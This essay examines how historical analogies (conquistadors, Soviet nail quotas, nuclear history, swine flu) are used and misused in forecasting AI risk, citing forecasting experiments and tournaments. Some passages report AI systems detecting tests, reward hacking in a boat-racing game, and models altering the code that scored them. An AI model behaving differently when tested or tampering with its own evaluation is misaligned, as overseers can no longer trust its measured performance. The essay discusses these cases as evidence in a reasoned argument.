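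Encouraging experts to imagine alternatives made many of them more open-minded. But the more effort they put into imagining different possibilities, the more likely they were to assign too many outcomes too high a probability.

One such what-if is whether Cortés would have failed if the Tlaxcalan general Xicotencatl had kept fighting him. People who think superior technology always wins will probably say that another Spaniard would soon have succeeded. People who think AI is controllable will probably stress how close Cortés came to defeat. A fair test is to ask the same question about a case that ended the other way. For example, anyone who stresses how close Cortés came to defeat should also ask how close de Soto, whose expedition failed, came to success.

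### Do analogies make forecasts more accurate?

People often stop searching when they find a past case that suits them. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on a single comparison, with the Welsh port of Milford Haven. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

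Green and Armstrong (2004) tell this story in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* to explain why forecasters need a more careful method. They sent experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguised where necessary, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes. Some experts just chose an outcome. Others listed similar past cases, wrote down how each resembled the new conflict and differed from it, rated the similarity out of ten, and matched each case's ending to one of the possible outcomes. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome matched to the most similar case as the forecast.

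| Method | Correct | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 28% | |
| Unaided experts | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies, all | 46% | 97 |
| Expert gave one past case | 38% | 53 |
| Expert gave two or more | 56% | 44 |
| Expert gave two or more and knew the closest at first hand | 60% | 23 |

The percentages are averages across the eight conflicts. First-hand knowledge of the past case seemed to help, but years of work as a conflict specialist didn't. The rule also did better than the experts who had supplied the cases. The experts made their own forecasts after listing the cases, and 42% were correct. They went against their own analogies in 22 forecasts and were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

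These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the methods at random, and 44 of the 106 forecasts they counted as "unaided" came from experts who had been asked for analogies but couldn't think of any. The structured forecasts therefore came only from people who could think of a relevant case, and who may already have understood the conflicts better. Two conflicts, the one over the dam and a pay dispute in professional sport, account for most of the improvement. Across the other six, the average gain was less than five percentage points, and in the nurses' dispute the unaided experts did better.

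Analogies may not be the best method for forecasting conflicts. Green also had students play the parts of the people involved, and 62% of the resulting forecasts were correct.

Later tests found smaller or less certain benefits. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two government schemes, one to help students buy laptops and one to teach parents about internet safety. The 20 who listed analogies were 8.4% more accurate than the 20 who used unaided judgement. Ten others used the Delphi method, in which they gave anonymous forecasts, saw a summary of the group's answers and revised their own. They were 27% more accurate than the unaided group. The remaining five met, compared analogies and agreed on joint forecasts, which were 54.4% more accurate than the unaided group's.

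The last figure comes from one group on one evening. The Delphi group had already beaten the unaided group on four of the five questions in its first round, before its members had seen any feedback, so it may have had better forecasters. *Relative performance of judgmental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* (Litsiou, Polychronakis and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern among 69 people with some expertise. Analogies improved their forecasts about projects such as the Olympic Games, and sharing the analogies in a group improved the forecasts further.

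The strongest evidence that training helps comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. One competing team, the Good Judgment Project, chose some of its volunteers at random for up to an hour of training. The course covered reference classes, their base rates and other principles of probability. The volunteers then forecast events such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. In each of the four years, the trained volunteers' forecasts scored 6% to 12% better than those of untrained volunteers.

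The contribution of comparison classes is less clear. In the fourth year, the trained volunteers marked which principles they had used, and comparison classes were the principle most clearly linked to accuracy. But volunteers may have marked that principle mainly on questions where a good comparison class existed. In the first year, a course that taught people to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases improved scores by 11%, compared with 10% for the course that covered comparison classes.

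### Do these results carry over to AI?

The tournament questions were about events only a few weeks to several months away, so forecasters soon learned whether they had been right. Many of the questions also had plenty of precedents. Forecasts about superintelligence have neither quick feedback nor plenty of precedents.

Some long-range forecasts succeed. Tetlock and several colleagues scored political forecasts that reached up to 25 years ahead. Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted which countries would acquire the bomb better than non-specialists did, but specialists in borders had no such advantage in predicting which borders would change. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts made decades ahead, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones.

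In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI specialists' was 3%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

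Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists in the tournament gave 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. That counts against the superforecasters' judgement of AI progress, but it doesn't show that their estimate of extinction risk was too low. The institute found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the questions resolved so far and their estimates of extinction risk.

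In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them discuss their disagreement for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Most expected to keep disagreeing whatever happened by 2030. They disagreed partly about how much weight to give humanity's long record of survival and gradual change, which is a dispute over which reference class to use.

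The experiments therefore give some reason to consider several cases and to decide how to use them before seeing what they imply. We can't infer from them how much more accurate this would make an AI forecast.

### Which likenesses matter?

An analogy with many similarities can still be poor evidence for a forecast if those similarities have little bearing on the outcome. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun, get their light from it and obey the same law of gravity. These similarities were poor evidence of life because a planet can have all of them and still have no air or water.

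In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse set stricter conditions. The features that the two cases share must be causally connected, in the familiar case, to the feature inferred in the new one, and the new case must not differ in anything essential to that connection. Paul Bartha developed a similar account in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). He asks people to state exactly how the relevant features are connected in the familiar case, then to look for a difference that would break the connection. Any number of other differences can be harmless. An analogy that passes Bartha's test is plausible enough to investigate, but the test doesn't give it a probability.

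Miller's Volkswagen example is a fairly good analogy. The engine software could recognise an official test, and the company profited when its cars passed. The AI equivalent would be a system that can tell tests from ordinary use and a training process that rewards it for passing. Researchers have found that current models can often recognise a test. The physical differences between engines and AI systems don't matter, but it may matter that Volkswagen's engineers meant to cheat. A writer who uses this case therefore has to explain how training could produce the same behaviour when nobody planned it. The case gives researchers a good reason to look for such behaviour in AI, but tests of AI systems are much better evidence of whether it exists.

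A person's training and knowledge also shape which cases look similar to them, according to *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, an article about legal reasoning. Someone who learned about the conquest of Mexico in school thinks of 500 Spaniards fighting an empire, while a historian of Mexico knows that tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans fought alongside them. Few people know both sixteenth-century Mexico and modern AI well enough to make the whole comparison alone.

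The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May taught government officials a method for using historical analogies. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they advised officials to write down what was known, unclear and presumed about a situation, and then to list how it was like and unlike any past case they compared it with.

One of their examples was the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier in New Jersey died of a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and the US government decided to vaccinate the whole country. A list of differences from 1918 would have included the single death, the lack of any known spread beyond the soldier's base, and antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many of the earlier pandemic's victims. The expected pandemic never came. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped the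 programme, partly because of reports of a rare form of paralysis.

Early on, public health professor Russell Alexander asked what new evidence would make the planners change course, but they never properly answered him. Neustadt and May recommended that officials ask this about every important presumption. Their advice is sensible, but they based it on case studies of good and bad decisions. Green and Armstrong found no earlier experiment that tested a structured use of analogies.

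### Should people stop using analogies for AI?

Matthew Barnett, who had disputed Kokotajlo's use of the conquistadors, argued in 2024 that people should largely stop relying on analogies in debates about AI risk. He listed comparisons with aliens, octopuses, engineered viruses, corporations and the sorcerer's apprentice, and suspected that people often chose them for the mood they created. For example, the researcher Ajeya Cotra had repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee. The chimpanzee may be cute when young but could tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asked why a golden retriever would be a worse comparison. He accepted that the chimpanzee comparison could show that a carefully raised AI might turn on people, but not that it was likely to.

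Barnett also noticed that people who worry about AI are good at finding faults in comparisons they dislike. Cotra, for example, rejected a comparison between AI and Google Maps because programmers design how Google Maps behaves, whereas developers train an AI without writing out what it will do. In Bartha's terms, this is a critical difference. Barnett wanted people to examine the comparison with chimpanzees just as strictly.

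Barnett then said he expected companies to shape AI systems to do human jobs, people to inspect and select them, and regulation to grow as the systems became more important. He called this a fairly simple extension of existing trends. One reader replied that Barnett was relying on intuition too, because he had given no detailed model or concrete predictions, and that an analogy at least makes the argument clear.

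The reader had a point, because extending a trend also involves choosing one. But forecasters can learn from new data that a trend has ended, whereas they can't learn how an AI behaves by studying chimpanzees. Barnett's golden retriever suggests that anyone who still wants to use an analogy would benefit from looking for an equally natural one that supports the opposite conclusion and explaining why it fits less well.

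Nuclear weapons are a more serious comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy say that AI has many ordinary uses, is harder to detect than a weapons programme, and comes largely from private companies. Hatz answers that several uses of the analogy don't depend on close similarity. Researchers borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence. They point to nuclear policies that failed, or that would not work for AI. They also cite the ambitious plans of the 1940s to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously.

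This is convincing for concepts and for widening the range of options, but less so for warnings. A warning from a past failure needs a shared cause just as much as a recommendation based on a past success. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States proposed that an international body should control all dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union refused. One study in the review concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead, and that rivals would reject an AI agreement that did the same. That seems sensible, but it depends on why the plan failed. Other researchers also blame Cold War tensions, excessive secrecy and US domestic politics. If those mattered more, a fairer agreement on AI might fail too.

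Even a well-documented history can support conflicting advice. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard had at best limited success persuading colleagues to keep their nuclear fission research secret. The philosopher Toby Ord noted that Soviet spies penetrated even the wartime bomb project, and concluded that an AI developer's rivals would stay close behind. Others in the review think secrecy itself does harm because it damages the trust countries need to cooperate.

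Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so the review probably misses people who studied nuclear history and found nothing useful in it. The review is good evidence of how researchers use the nuclear analogy, but it can't show whether the analogy improves their advice.

### Six standards for using a historical case

These findings suggest six standards for anyone who uses history in an argument about AI:

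1. Say what the case is meant to show. Barnett could accept the chimpanzee as a possibility and reject it as a forecast, but readers can't make that distinction if the writer leaves the purpose unclear.
2. Check the story against current specialist work. Green and Armstrong's experts did better with cases they knew at first hand. Nobody has first-hand knowledge of the Aztec empire, so the people who study its records are the best substitute.
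3. Name the causal link the comparison needs, and look for a difference that would break it. Gilovich's students responded to boxcars and the name of a hall, which had no causal link to the crisis.
4. Look for cases that ended differently. The officials who approved the refinery at Eastport stopped at one port that had not yet had its accident.
5. Decide which cases to include, and how to use them, before looking at what they imply. Tetlock's experts accepted or rejected near misses to suit their theories, and Green and Armstrong's did worse when they overruled their own analogies.
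6. Say what evidence would reverse the conclusion, as Russell Alexander asked the swine flu planners to do.

Experiments give some support to the second and fifth of these six, while the sixth comes mainly from case studies. Nobody has tested whether people who follow all six make better forecasts about AI.

### Did a Soviet factory make one giant nail?

The story of the giant nail in Miller's catalogue is a convenient test because it is simple and almost everyone who tells it draws the same lesson. In some versions, planners first measured output by the number of nails and got thousands of tiny ones, then switched to weight and got a few huge ones. The people who tell it seldom name the factory, the town or the year.

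A 1954 cartoon in *Krokodil* shows a single nail as long as the workshop. Someone asks who needs such a nail, and the answer is that the factory has met its plan. Alec Nove, a leading Western specialist on the Soviet economy, described it as a cartoon, but many later writers tell the story as fact. *Krokodil* was an official magazine that often mocked bad management, so the joke suggests that its readers knew the problem, even if no such nail existed.

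Specialists on the Soviet economy have better examples. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made the heaviest chandeliers they could because planners measured output in tons. Factories made sheet glass too thick when their targets were in tons, and too thin when planners switched to square metres. For *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), the economist Joseph Berliner interviewed emigrants who had worked in Soviet industry, and they described many ways of meeting a target without doing what the planners wanted. The meat campaign in Ryazan ended worse than any of these, because in 1960 the region delivered only about a sixth of the meat that Larionov had promised.

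Khrushchev was criticising officials he wanted to reform, and Berliner's witnesses had chosen to leave the Soviet Union, so both sources may exaggerate. They still agree with each other and with complaints in the Soviet press. But the country also put up many buildings, which must have needed plenty of ordinary nails, so targets didn't always distort production this badly. To estimate how often targets did, a researcher would have to choose an industry and a period in advance and count the targets that worked as well as those that failed.

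Miller's claim depends on a causal mechanism in which someone rewards a measure instead of the result they want, and whoever is being rewarded can raise the measure without producing the result. AI researchers have seen this happen directly. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing. The boat circled, hitting the same targets, and scored about 20% more than human players without completing the race. METR reported in 2025 that newer models sometimes altered the code that was supposed to score them. These cases support Miller's claim better than any example from a Soviet factory could, because they involve AI.

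Soviet planners knew about the problem for decades and kept changing their measures, but new distortions kept appearing. This is some evidence, which the boat race can't provide, that better targets alone may not solve the problem for AI either. One possibly critical difference is that AI developers can test a new score in days and retrain the system if it fails, while a Soviet ministry might need a year to discover that it had ordered the wrong glass. If this sort of cheating became rarer as AI systems became more capable, the Soviet record would no longer be a reason to worry more about AI.
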